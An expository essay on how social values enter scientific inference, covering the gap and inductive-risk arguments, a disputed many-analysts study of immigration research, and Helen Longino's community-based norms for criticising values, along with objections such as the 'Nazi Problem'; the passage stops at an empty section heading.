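# Methods for selecting social values in scientific research

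## Why research needs social values and what it means to select them

Scientists make choices that their data do not settle. A toxicologist who tests a solvent on rats has to decide how long to run the trial, which borderline growths to count as tumours, which earlier studies to trust, and how strong the evidence must be before she reports that the solvent causes cancer. Social values, meaning moral and political commitments such as a concern for public health or for jobs at the solvent plant, help to settle some of these choices. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether such values belong in research at all. If they do, there is the further question of how researchers should choose them and how to tell a good choice from a bad one.

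Feminist philosophers have done much of the work on that problem. They came to it through complaints about existing science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* includes among these the complaint that science had produced theories that represent women as inferior. A critic who says this and brings feminist values to her own research needs to explain why her values are better than the ones she wants to remove.

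The philosopher Helen Longino divides the values at issue into constitutive and contextual values. Constitutive values define good science. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino works from a list by the historian Thomas Kuhn: accuracy (agreement with observation), consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope, and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Contextual, or social, values come from the social setting in which people do science. Other writers call constitutive values "epistemic" or "cognitive" and contextual values "non-epistemic".

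The value-free ideal is the view that only constitutive values may influence scientific inference. Brown notes in *For Values in Science* that its defenders usually let social values influence the choice of projects and the limits on acceptable methods. A scientist may study childhood leukaemia because she cares about children, and an ethics committee may forbid a cruel experiment. But under the ideal, neither concern may affect her judgement of whether the data support her hypothesis. The ideal is attractive because people with opposed politics could then rely on the same findings.

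The value-free ideal is a standard for how scientists should reason, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it. A critic has to show that scientists ought to use social values when they weigh evidence, even if they could manage without them. Brown reports a near consensus among specialists that critics have shown this, though defences of the ideal still appear fairly regularly. He also holds that a philosopher who allows social values into inference, even under strict conditions, has given up the ideal.

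### The gap between data and hypothesis

One argument against the ideal starts from what makes something evidence. In *Evidence and Hypothesis*, Longino (1979) gives the example of a mother who finds red spots on her daughter's stomach. If the mother believes that red spots are a symptom of measles, she will take them as evidence that the girl has measles. If she believes that they come from a gastric disorder, she will take them as evidence of that instead. Longino also imagines a parent, admittedly an unlikely one, who associates red spots with good health and good fortune and so takes them as evidence that the child is well. What the spots are taken as evidence of depends on a background assumption, a belief that connects them to some further state of affairs and without which they would be evidence of nothing.

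The mother could check her assumption by looking up medical records to see how often children with such spots turned out to have measles. This is worth doing, but it relies on further assumptions, namely that the doctors diagnosed those children correctly and that her daughter resembles them in the ways that matter. Evidence can support a background assumption only with the help of other assumptions. In ordinary life people stop checking when they reach assumptions that nobody doubts, which happens quickly with measles.

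The same is true in science. The regular alternation of day and night is evidence that the earth spins if one already accepts that the earth goes round the sun, but in the older, earth-centred astronomy it was evidence that the sun goes round the earth. Longino also points out that data often consist of correlations while the hypothesis is causal, and no rule of logic leads from one to the other. A simpler case is a graph with a finite number of points. Many curves pass through all of them but give different predictions for the next point. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit more than one hypothesis.

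The "gap argument" puts social values into that space. Data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, which the data alone do not determine. Something else must therefore help determine them, and social values may legitimately do so. Goldenberg (2013), in *How can Feminist Theories of Evidence Assist Clinical Reasoning and Decision-making?*, takes the argument's name from the philosopher Kristen Intemann and attributes versions of it to Longino and Lynn Hankinson Nelson.

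The red spots example is not enough to support the last step. The belief that red spots are a symptom of measles is factual, and we can settle it without any political commitment. But suppose a team asks whether a job retraining programme improves people's wellbeing, and finds that participants earn more and see less of their children. Whether those results are evidence of an improvement depends on what wellbeing consists of, which is partly a moral question. Brown treats the value-laden content of such concepts as a separate major argument against the ideal, and it may be the more persuasive one for the human sciences.

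A defender of the ideal might also try to fill the gap with constitutive values alone, for example by choosing the simplest of the curves that fit the data points. Longino replies first that constitutive values conflict with each other, especially accuracy and breadth of scope. No theory fully satisfies them all, so somebody must decide how to trade them off. Her second reply is that there are alternatives to the usual list. In feminist writing on the sciences she finds a preference for novelty, and for theories that give equal standing to different kinds of entity instead of reducing them all to one basic kind. The latter preference conflicts directly with simplicity in one common sense, that of positing few kinds of thing. Longino therefore doubts that any such list can serve as a test of theories in every context, and so doubts that the distinction between constitutive and contextual values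 can be maintained.

Even if she is right, the argument proves less than its users sometimes want. Brown observes that many older arguments from underdetermination leave it unclear whether scientists fail to achieve value-freedom or should not aim at it. The claim that data leave room for social values is a logical one, and it doesn't settle the moral question of whether scientists should let social values fill that room. The second argument addresses that question directly.

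### The cost of being wrong

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The solvent example shows how this risk brings values into research. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the solvent harms people. A regulator can treat it as harmful or safe, and either decision could be wrong. If she treats a harmless solvent as harmful, the false alarm closes the plant unnecessarily, causing a loss *F*. If she treats a harmful solvent as safe, she misses the harm and people fall ill, causing a loss *M*. Both losses are relative to the outcome of the correct decision, so a correct decision has zero loss.

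The expected cost of treating the solvent as harmful is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of treating it as safe is *p* × *M*. A regulator who wants the lower expected cost should treat the solvent as harmful when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the rule:

treat the solvent as harmful when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

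If the two errors are equally bad, *F* = *M* and the threshold is 0.5. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *M* = 9*F* and the threshold is *F*/(10*F*), or 0.1. If the rat study puts *p* at 0.3, a regulator who thinks the errors are equally bad leaves the solvent on the market, while one who thinks a missed harm is nine times worse restricts it, even if they agree on every fact about the rats.

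No measurement gives the ratio of *M* to *F*. Hospital records and company accounts can help estimate how many people would fall ill and how many would lose their jobs, but not how many lost jobs are as bad as one case of cancer. An economist could measure what people would pay to avoid the risk, but someone would first have to decide that willingness to pay, which tends to rise with income, is the right measure of how bad an illness is.

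So far this is a rule for regulators, and a defender of the value-free ideal can accept it. Heather Douglas, the philosopher whose papers from 2000 onwards gave the argument its present form, applies it to scientists. As Brown explains her reasoning, scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, including the responsibility to think about the predictable consequences of their mistakes. A toxicologist who announces that a solvent is safe can foresee what will happen if she is wrong. To weigh those consequences, she needs social values when deciding whether the evidence is good enough, which is where the ideal forbids them. The argument covers only cases where somebody can foresee such consequences, and an error about the age of a distant star, for example, may harm nobody.

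Brown thinks the only step in this reasoning that can plausibly be attacked is the one from foreseeable consequences to the scientist's own use of values. The classic objection, which he traces to Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is that she should defer the decision. She should report only that *p* is 0.3, and the regulator can then apply whatever threshold the public wants.

Brown gives several answers to this, some stronger than others. One, which goes back to Richard Rudner in 1953, is that the statement that *p* is 0.3 might itself be wrong, so asserting it also carries a risk. That is true, though Brown allows that the risk may matter less in practice with each such step. Another answer is that scientists who make only claims so cautious that they can hardly be false may leave a regulator with nothing to act on, and deciding how much usefulness to give up for caution again depends on values.

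The answer that seems hardest to escape is that the toxicologist made choices that affected the risk of error before anyone calculated *p*. Some of the growths on her slides were borderline. Counting them as tumours raised *p* and with it the chance of a false alarm, while leaving them out raised the chance of a missed harm. She made similar choices about the dose, the strain of rat and the statistical model, so the 0.3 that reaches the regulator already depends on them. She could publish *p* under two or three counting rules and let the regulator pick, and for a few choices that would work well. But Brown, following Joyce Havstad and others, argues that there are too many of these decisions, and that they are too complex, for scientists to hand them all over.

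### Seventy-one teams with the same data

A social science experiment gives some idea of how far such choices can move a result, and of how hard it is to show that values lie behind them. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) reported the experiment in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. The organisers first asked 158 researchers whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. The researchers, working in 71 teams, then received the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Each team reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as it saw fit. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the project's data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*.

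The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates clustered around zero but spread widely, from a fall of about 7 percentage points at the 10th percentile to a rise of about 5 at the 90th.

The 2022 paper had concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread. Its preferred analysis compared teams while holding their methods constant. Borjas suspected that this hid the effect of researchers' views, because those views might influence which methods they chose. He and Breznau therefore compared the teams without holding methods constant. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration, counting a team as anti-immigration if even one member had restrictive views.

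The raw averages differed little, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, where 0.01 is one percentage point of support. Adjusting for the teams' disciplines, size and experience widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Combinations of five design choices, such as whether to measure immigration as the number of foreign-born residents or as yearly arrivals, accounted for about two thirds of that gap. Other participants, who graded the designs without seeing the results, gave both the pro- and anti-immigration teams lower average marks than they gave the moderates.

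Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. The experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias and could not randomly assign political views to researchers. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the confidence intervals range from small effects to large ones.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) have since disputed the result itself in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers, then traced the association to what they call a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With those restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting of the 2022 paper. A Substack essay, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that some teams were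 excluded because they were the only ones in their academic discipline category, and a team with no others to compare it with drops out of the estimate. According to the same essay, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81 of them. Borjas and Breznau had found a significant effect in 88% of their own 883 variants, using a looser threshold of significance. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was any coding error and stand by their conclusions.

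It would be unwise to cite the study as proof that researchers' politics shape their findings, because the raw difference is small and the larger one depends on how the analyst sorts teams into disciplines. The dispute does not undermine the spread of the original estimates. Competent people with the same data and question chose different methods and got both positive and negative results, which illustrates the gap argument. Whether political values filled the gap here remains open. Even a confirmed link would only describe what researchers do, and few people on any side would want a researcher to choose her model based on her hopes about immigration.

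### Which values, in which role, and who decides

That last worry is about the role a value plays, and it would remain even if everyone shared the researcher's hopes. Debates about values in science often confuse it with two other matters. Brown separates the question of whether science should be value-free from the question of how to manage values if it should not be. Some philosophers now call the second question the new demarcation problem. It has at least three parts, and the solvent case illustrates each one separately.

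Selecting social values involves three decisions. The first is which values count and how much weight each gets, such as whether public health outweighs employment at the plant, and by how much. The second is what those values may do. They might set the threshold that *p* must pass or, more contentiously, guide the reading of borderline slides. Hardly anyone would defend letting them lead the toxicologist to discard results she dislikes. The third is whether the toxicologist, her profession, an elected government or the people who live beside the plant should decide.

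Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A company chemist and a public health officer might agree that a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but disagree about whether that ratio should be allowed to affect how anyone reads a slide. Two toxicologists might agree that values belong in the threshold but disagree about whether local residents should set it. A town meeting can follow every rule of fair procedure and still settle on a ratio that fails to account for the plant's cleaners, who work at night and have the highest exposure. A single official with no mandate can happen to pick a ratio that most people would accept on reflection.

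Feminist empiricists, who hold that knowledge rests on experience and explain how gender and other social values shape inquiry, have developed two main accounts of how to select values. Goldenberg, a philosopher of medicine, distinguished them in 2013. The first, which she calls community-based social knowledge, is led by Longino and Nelson and relies on organised criticism among people with different outlooks, under Longino's norms for a scientific community. The second, which she calls values as evidence, comes from Elizabeth Anderson and Sharyn Clough. They hold that experience can count for or against a value, so researchers can test values with methods they already have. Anderson argues that values influence evidence and evidence influences values in turn. Goldenberg favours the second account because a doctor who has to treat a patient today cannot wait for an ideal community to assemble.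 Her division is useful but may be too sharp. ChoGlueck and Lloyd argued in 2023 that Longino's view already lets evidence support or refute some values, and that Longino says explicitly when it can and cannot. If they are right, the two camps disagree less about whether anyone can test a value than about whether a person can do so without a community of critics.

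## How criticism within a scientific community is meant to correct values

Longino argues that background assumptions determine what the data are evidence for, and that social values help people choose those assumptions. If she is right, a researcher could apparently reach any conclusion by picking assumptions to suit it. Longino raises this worry herself, asking what stops knowledge from being "the tool of social and personal interests" (quoted in Levisohn 2001).

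In Longino's account, scientists with different outlooks criticise one another's assumptions, including the values in them, and the community keeps the ones that hold up. She calls this view contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because observation and experiment remain the grounds for a theory that are hardest to overturn, and contextual because background assumptions also play a part. Longino set out the view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and developed it in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), where she disputes the common belief that social influences on science are a source of bias and irrationality.

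The idea that criticism improves belief is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* names John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper among its earlier defenders. It says Popper thought that critics eliminate false theories, while Mill thought that they also improve the theories people hold. Longino is closer to Mill. According to *Two Millian Arguments*, she reads him as arguing that free critical dialogue lets a community overcome bias. The difference matters for values because people who meet a good objection to a value often keep it but change how they apply it. For example, a toxicologist who cares about jobs at the solvent plant can still care about them after a critic points out that she forgot the workers' health.

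### How a hidden assumption comes to light

Until the 1970s, for example, primatologists concentrated almost entirely on male animals, especially their fights and rankings, as Bueter recounts in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*. They described females as passive and nurturing. Probably few of them would have listed "males determine the social life of the group" among their hypotheses. People rarely notice such an assumption in themselves, because it has never occurred to them that they could doubt it. The primatologists would not have found the mistake in their own notes either, since an observer who records only what males do will collect no evidence of rivalry between females.

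In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann criticised how her colleagues recorded behaviour. Many studies did not explain how the observer had decided what to record. Usually the observer had written down as much as possible, which in effect meant whatever seemed important to them. Altmann called this ad libitum sampling. She proposed, among other methods, that observers choose an animal or group and a set of behaviours in advance, then watch for a fixed period. Around the same time, more women and more feminists entered the field and questioned its focus on males. Researchers who looked beyond this focus saw females competing with each other, males cooperating, and males interacting with infants. These observations contradicted the older view that females were passive.

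In rough outline, Longino's account is that someone who does not share an assumption notices that a conclusion depends on it and says so publicly. The people who relied on the assumption then have to defend it, revise it or drop it. Longino calls criticism that changes a community's beliefs in this way transformative criticism.

The case doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new people and how much from the new sampling methods, because both arrived at about the same time. If most of it came from the methods, a careful researcher in a uniform community might have done just as well, although someone first had to doubt the old notes. Bueter also points out that Altmann's method does not guarantee unbiased results, and an observer using it still has to decide which animal to watch.

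Longino says in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that once critics expose an assumption, the community must abandon it only if they also show that it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other assumptions, values or goals. If they show only that the assumption lacks firm support and that people could reasonably assume something else, the community may keep it. Its members should then admit that the assumption is optional and become less confident in what they based on it.

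### Objectivity by degree

Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal can no longer define objectivity as keeping one's values out of one's work. Koskinen writes in *Values and Objectivity* that some of them want to abandon the word. Longino keeps it but applies it to communities. As Goldenberg explains the view, a theory is objective if it has survived rigorous public scrutiny, and the process is more objective the better that scrutiny exposes and tests assumptions.

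Suppose that two laboratories report that the solvent is safe. The first has its work reviewed only by colleagues who trained under the same supervisor. The second publishes its slides, and epidemiologists and a doctor employed by the plant's union spend a year looking for faults in them. On Longino's account, the second report has a better claim to objectivity, even if the scientists in both laboratories are equally honest and equally sympathetic to the chemical industry. This comparison is easy because the second laboratory does better in every respect. Longino offers no scale for harder ones, such as comparing a field that has excellent journals but hardly any women with a field that has many women but poor journals.

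Personal detachment therefore matters much less than it does under the value-free ideal, since a partisan scientist can contribute to objective research if capable opponents check her work. Longino argues that watching for personal bias does nothing about values that the whole community shares, so even a scrupulous scientist cannot make up for a community in which everyone thinks as she does. Rolin (2021) treats Longino's norms as rules for communities, in contrast to ideals that make individual scientists accountable.

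### The four norms

Discussion alone does not produce this kind of scrutiny. If everyone in a seminar gradually adopts the professor's opinion, even plenty of discussion has only spread one person's outlook. Longino wants people to act as real checks on each other, and she lists four conditions under which she thinks they can.

She calls for publicly recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning, such as a journal that prints critiques alongside the original authors' replies. A chemical company breaks this norm if it keeps its rat study confidential and asks only its own staff for comments. A field also breaks it, less obviously, when everyone in it knows that a famous result is shaky but says so only in private.

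Longino also requires uptake of criticism, meaning that a community must not only tolerate dissent but change its beliefs over time in response to it. The primatologists who changed what they observed, and how they sampled it, met this norm. A regulator breaks it by inviting comments on a draft risk assessment, then publishing the draft unaltered without replying to any of them. The community need not accept every criticism, but the norm is hard to apply when its existing beliefs are right. A field that has answered each objection well and changed nothing can look much like one that has stopped listening, and telling them apart requires reading the answers.

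The norm of public standards requires shared criteria that critics can appeal to. For Longino, these include research goals, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. Toxicologists meet the norm if they publish their rule for counting tumours before anyone looks at a slide. If they then broke that rule, a worker at the plant could object, since Longino allows anyone to judge a community's work by its standards, even people who do not accept all of them. A referee who rejects a paper as "not real science" without naming a criterion breaks the norm, because the author has nothing to answer.

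Public standards also limit which objections a community has to answer. Toxicologists who want to know whether the solvent causes cancer must respond to a cleaner who objects that they measured exposure only during the day. They can ignore a shareholder who objects that the finding will lower the share price, because the price has no bearing on their question. If their goal were to advise on whether to close the plant, economic objections would become relevant.

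Critics can challenge the standards themselves, holding some fixed while they question another. For a long time medical researchers tested many treatments only on men and male animals, then assumed that the results applied to everyone. Bueter reports that some of the treatments turned out to be less effective in women or to have worse side effects for them. A critic could therefore object by appealing to accuracy, which the researchers already valued, without having to convert them to feminism.

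The last norm is tempered equality of intellectual authority. A consensus should result from critical dialogue that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power or from shutting out people who disagree. The norm creates a duty to include people, but it does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or record. Longino had already made that qualification in 1996, before "tempered" was added to the name. A panel meets the norm if the chair gives a doctoral student's objection the same hearing as a Nobel laureate's and the members judge both on their content. If a funder ends a dispute by paying only one side to continue, the field has broken the norm.

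Universities broke this norm for centuries by refusing to admit women. Bueter describes how scientists claimed that women were less rational than men, while the exclusion kept out the people best placed to challenge that claim. Universities no longer formally bar women, but in 2018 women still made up only about 26% of full professors in Europe, although they were more than half of the students. This gap does not by itself prove that the norm is still being broken. Researchers disagree about its causes, and only some of the suggested ones, such as biased evaluation or a habit of interrupting women, would count as failing to treat people as intellectual equals.

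### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

The early evolution of tool use is a harder test than primatology because researchers cannot observe it. Anthropologists have fitted chipped stones, which are among the oldest known human tools, into two very different accounts of how humans evolved.

Male scientists developed the earlier account, known as man-the-hunter. In this story, men made stone tools to kill and butcher animals, and hunting large prey rewarded planning, cooperation and eventually speech. Once men had weapons, they no longer needed big canine teeth for fighting, so these teeth became smaller over generations. Women appear mainly as mothers who wait for meat.

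Feminist anthropologists developed the woman-the-gatherer account in the 1970s. They started from the needs of pregnant and nursing women, who required more food than men and also had to feed their children. As forest gave way to grassland and food became harder to find, women had the most to gain from tools. The first tools would have been digging sticks and carrying containers, made of materials that have since rotted away. Some of the surviving stones may have been used to prepare plants. In this account, canine teeth shrank because females preferred to mate with less aggressive males.

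Like the mother with the red spots, supporters of the hunting and gathering accounts rely on assumptions to interpret their evidence. They can take the same sharpened stone as evidence of hunting if they assume that men's activities drove human evolution, or of gathering and preparing food if they assume that women's activities did. While only the hunting account existed, its supporters could easily think that the stones alone supported it. The rival account made their assumption visible. Bueter uses the field's focus on hunting as an example of androcentricity, or research centred on men's activities, since researchers chose this focus because they saw hunting as typically male.

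Critics can settle some parts of the dispute. Microscopic wear on a stone's edge may show whether someone used it to cut meat or plants. Fossils and chemical traces in bone give information about diet. Anthropologists can check how much of present-day foragers' food comes from hunting and whether only the men hunt, but they must then defend the assumption that these people live much as early humans did. Critics can also correct mistakes in reasoning. Wood rots while stone lasts, so the lack of ancient digging sticks is not evidence that nobody used them, but supporters of the gathering account cannot count the missing sticks as evidence for it either.

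These checks cannot show who held a particular stone, because the sex of its user can't be determined from a worn edge. Nor can they directly settle whose work drove the evolution of intelligence. Under Longino's rule about abandoning assumptions, supporters of each account may keep their starting assumption if it survives these checks, but they have to give up the idea that the stones prove it. A critic from outside both groups might add that both assume one sex was mainly responsible for making us human, which neither group had much reason to point out to the other.

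The feminist account could therefore improve the science without being true. Its supporters gave their colleagues a reason to distinguish the stones from interpretations of them, and to look at evidence about plants, mothers and children. Longino counts feminist work in physical anthropology since the 1970s, along with the work on primates, as a classic example of values improving research, because feminists noticed new phenomena and found new connections between familiar ones. Someone with different politics can accept this claim about what feminists' values led them to investigate and still reject the feminist account.

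### Values in the standards themselves

Critics of either account of early tools might appeal to public standards such as simplicity and consistency. Longino objects that such standards are less neutral than they look, and she supports this objection by comparing Kuhn's list with the feminist alternative in detail.

Accuracy, which Longino also calls empirical adequacy, is the only virtue on both lists. The feminist list also includes novelty, a preference for theories that depart from accepted ones or explain things scientists have neglected, and what Longino calls ontological heterogeneity, a preference for giving different kinds of entity equal standing. She connects this last virtue to rejecting theories of inferiority, which treat one group, such as middle-class white men, as the standard and describe everyone else as falling short of it.

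Mutuality of interaction is a preference for explanations in which things influence each other over explanations in which an active factor controls a passive one. Bueter describes the anthropologist Emily Martin's study of textbooks that presented fertilisation as the sperm forcing its way into a passive egg. Researchers later found that sperm are too weak to force their way in, and that structures on the egg's surface take part in the process. In this case, the preference for mutual influence favoured an explanation that included the egg's role, which scientists had overlooked.

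The last two virtues concern the use of research. Applicability to human needs favours work that could reduce hunger, improve health or protect the environment. Diffusion of power favours research that people can use and take part in without rare expertise or costly equipment, such as work on hygiene or small-scale farming. Longino considers both more relevant to deciding what to study than to deciding what is probably true.

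She says there is no evidence that women naturally think in these ways. The virtues would be feminist because researchers who use them are more likely to notice unequal power between men and women where it exists. She uses this list to show what is optional about the usual one, and doesn't argue that feminists should adopt it.

Consistency with accepted theories is a good guide to truth if those theories are true. But if the theories leave out women's activities, a researcher who insists on consistency will probably leave them out too. Longino cites critics who find this problem even in feminist primatology. They say that researchers such as Sarah Blaffer Hrdy gave females a larger role but kept the framework of sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by its evolutionary advantages, along with some old assumptions about human nature. They also suggest that other scientists took the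 work seriously partly because it left basic theory unchanged.

Longino's example for simplicity comes from economics. A standard model treats a household as one person, the head, whose interests match those of everyone else at home. The model is simple in that it contains only one kind of economic actor. A feminist alternative allows the members to have different interests and unequal power. If both models fit the data equally well, an economist who prefers the simpler one as more likely to be true needs a reason to think that the world is simple in this way. Without such a reason, Longino says, the preference serves politics, because the model hides conflicts within families and helps to legitimise policies that assume there are none. *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues* (1995) concludes more generally that in some contexts the only reasons for preferring a virtue from either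 list are social and political.

The argument shows convincingly that an economist can't simply assume the simpler model is more likely to be true, and that her choice of model may affect which family policies look sensible. It doesn't follow that she chose it for political reasons, since she may just have wanted equations she could solve. The argument also depends heavily on the condition that both models fit equally well. Economists could check whether families spend money differently when a benefit goes to the mother instead of the father. If families do, that would be evidence against the single-actor model's accuracy, and economists could criticize the model without arguing about simplicity.

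Longino claims only that the usual virtues are sometimes politically regressive. In a society that really valued equality, she says, a preference for simplicity might have no such effect. Scientists may still have good reasons to rely on simplicity in a particular setting, but they have to state those reasons and let others criticise them.

### What the process selects

Longino's norms are rules for criticising values, and she does not derive from them a list of values that scientists should hold. A value enters research as part of a background assumption. Critics examine the assumption, and the community keeps, changes or abandons it. The remaining values are those that nobody has yet given the community sufficient reason to drop. The outcome depends on which values people proposed and who criticised them.

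Goldenberg writes that consensus determines whether the community accepts, rejects or modifies a hypothesis. Under Longino's norms, however, a majority cannot make an assumption acceptable by outnumbering its critics, because equality of intellectual authority explicitly rules out a consensus that a majority has imposed. If 90 toxicologists count a missed harm as no worse than a false alarm and one colleague shows that their reasoning ignores the night cleaners, they must answer her argument rather than outvote her. Longino admits that the norms are idealistic and have little practical force against people with power. She thinks they are useful because they give critics grounds for saying that a consensus is defective.

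A value can also survive criticism and still be wrong. A group may share an assumption so completely that no member thinks to question it, and Longino concedes that good procedures can then reinforce it, since it appears to have passed every test. She therefore calls a claim narrowly justified if it has survived criticism from every perspective available within the community, and broadly justified if it has also survived criticism from perspectives outside it. The relevant outsiders may live far away or may not be born yet, so Longino treats every result as provisional. Two communities could also follow the norms faithfully and end up with different values, and her critics charge that they could end up with terrible ones.

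Longino explains what someone should do when well-supported research offends their values. Suppose that behaviour geneticists had evidence for a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores, and that this evidence was impeccable by their field's standards. In Longino's view, a person committed to equality should treat her dislike of the theory as a reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well, not as a reason to reject the theory. Longino's example of such an alternative is the psychologist Claude Steele's proposal that anxiety about performance lowers the scores of some groups.

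She argues that this is good advice whatever the world is like. Some processes may be so complex that no single theory captures them, in which case the new theory may reveal something the old one missed. If there is only one correct theory, scientists have no reason to believe they have found it until they have tested it against the alternatives, so someone still needs to develop those alternatives. In both cases, a scientist chooses where to look based on her values, and the alternative has to match the evidence as well as its rival does.

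Following the advice takes time and money, and it suits some subjects better than others. Scientists who study human behaviour can work with several incompatible approaches for decades, and Longino thinks that they learn more by doing so. Engineers who have to estimate how long the materials in a nuclear waste store will last cannot leave the matter open. Longino acknowledges this and says that advisory panels should consider more than one framework before they act, but she does not say how they should then choose. She suggests starting from Rudner's 1953 paper, which means that the panel must still decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

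## Objections to leaving values to the scientific community

Most philosophers who object to Longino's account are feminists who share her politics and agree that science cannot do without social values. They worry that scientists could follow her norms faithfully and still keep bad values, or that following the norms could make matters worse.

### No preference for feminist values

Elizabeth Anderson and Kristen Intemann both object that Longino's four norms treat all values alike. None of the norms concerns the content of a value. Suppose one economist believes that a wife's career should come second to her husband's, and a feminist economist disagrees. Both can publish their reasoning, answer their critics, state their standards and listen carefully to their female colleagues. If they both do so, Longino has no ground for preferring the feminist's view.

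Anderson argued in 2004 that anyone who lets values into science needs a way to tell good uses of them from bad ones, and that Longino does not provide one. Intemann made a similar objection to the gap argument in 2005. Even if data never determine background assumptions, it doesn't follow that feminist values are a good reason for choosing one assumption over another. That requires a separate argument about the merits of those values.

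The best reply is that sexist values in science have usually depended on factual claims, which critics can attack under the norms. Longino describes how advocates of research programmes accused of sexism defended themselves by appealing to impartial method. If research shows that women are biologically less equipped for mathematics, they said, that is unfortunate but must be accepted. A critic can answer without mentioning equality, by asking what connects the test scores to biology and pointing out that the inference assumes boys and girls are equally prepared for the test. If teachers have treated them differently, the assumption is false by standards that both sides accept.

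This reply covers much of the sexism that feminists have found in science. But it doesn't apply to the economist, who may accept that women are as able as men and still rank husbands' careers first, without making a factual mistake that anyone could expose. A defender of Longino might say that courtroom rules of evidence don't settle whether theft is wrong, and are no worse for that. This seems a fair defence of the norms as rules for criticism, but it concedes the objection, because anyone who wants a reason to prefer feminist values must then look outside the norms.

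### The Nazi Problem

Longino argues that because people overlook the assumptions they share, a scientific community that wants to discover its own should actively recruit people who don't share them, including women and people of colour. Dan Hicks, a philosopher of science, argued in *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?* (2011) that this reasoning seems to apply equally well to misogynists and racists. For example, a biology department full of liberals should apparently recruit a Nazi to challenge its liberal assumptions. Hicks (2023) credits this "Nazi Problem" to Natalia Baeza, who raised it in a graduate seminar in about 2007, and thinks the revival of race science since then has made it more urgent.

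The word "actively" is important to the objection. Many people could accept a rule that requires a journal editor to read a racist's submission before rejecting it, but actively cultivating a perspective means doing more, such as setting aside posts and scholarships for the people who hold it.

The usual reply is that tempered equality of intellectual authority already excludes such people. A man who thinks women are incapable of science cannot sincerely treat them as intellectual equals, so the community has no duty to cultivate his view. Hicks calls this the good faith argument and rejects it because it would exclude some feminists too. Standpoint theorists believe that people in certain social positions understand some matters better than others do, so on Hicks's reading they cannot sincerely treat everyone as an equal either.

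Hicks's counterargument seems hasty. Longino's norm is tempered, so it allows for differences in what people know. A standpoint theorist who says that night cleaners understand exposure at the solvent plant better than the managers do can still hear the managers out and change her mind if they produce good measurements. The norm forbids deciding in advance that somebody's objections aren't worth hearing. But a racist can take advantage of the same leniency. He can claim that group differences in intelligence are simply a finding, discuss the claim courteously with Black colleagues and reply to their criticisms. Equality of authority rules out a racist who refuses to listen to Black colleagues, but it gives much weaker grounds for excluding one who listens and responds.

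Hicks reports another reply, which Heather Douglas made in 2023. Douglas describes "inquirer façades", people who imitate the exchange of criticism without ever letting it affect them. She argues that ideologues cannot keep up the imitation for long, and that genuine inquirers may ignore them once they are exposed. Hicks answers with the history of behaviour genetics, drawing on a 2014 study by Aaron Panofsky. Before 1969, behaviour geneticists deliberately kept eugenics and race science at the margins of their field, partly to avoid comparison with the Nazis. Then Arthur Jensen published a paper on IQ and school achievement that set off a public fight over race. Many of his colleagues were uncomfortable with the paper, but when critics attacked the whole field, its members united to defend it and adopted an absolute view of intellectual freedom, with no sense of responsibility for how racists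 used their work.

Researchers who work on race and intelligence have responded to technical criticism. Over the years they at least nominally replaced strong claims about heredity with claims about interactions between genes and environment, and moved from twin studies to studies of whole genomes. Critics inside and outside the field think these changes are inadequate, but the researchers can claim, with some justification, that they respond to criticism, as Douglas asks. Hicks adds that many right-wing intellectuals now present themselves as champions of open debate.

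Hicks also thinks closed-mindedness is the wrong charge to bring against Nazis. A woman who refuses to reconsider whether women should control their own lives is closed-minded on that question, and Hicks, following the philosopher Audrey Yap, sees little wrong with that. Hicks objects instead to what Nazis believe and do, and considers that reason enough not to cultivate them.

This is surely the right reason, but Longino's norms don't supply it. Whoever applies it has judged the content of a value before the community has criticised it. Some philosophers would restrict topics instead of people. Douglas thinks it may be reasonable to rule out research on race and intelligence because its record is so shoddy and it has done so much harm. *Two Millian Arguments* recounts Philip Kitcher's view that political and epistemological asymmetries in certain fields bias research towards conclusions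 that threaten underprivileged people, and that this can justify limits on inquiry there. Topics have been closed before. In 1775 the French Académie des Sciences announced that it would consider no more perpetual motion machines, having spent decades on failed ones.

The precedent suggests a reply that stays closer to Longino. Cultivating a perspective is meant to expose unexamined assumptions. Scientists have heard the case for racial hierarchy for well over a century and know its arguments thoroughly, so another advocate would probably expose very little. This considerably weakens the duty to cultivate racist perspectives, but the reply would not apply to a hateful view that was new.

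### Diversity of values or of social position

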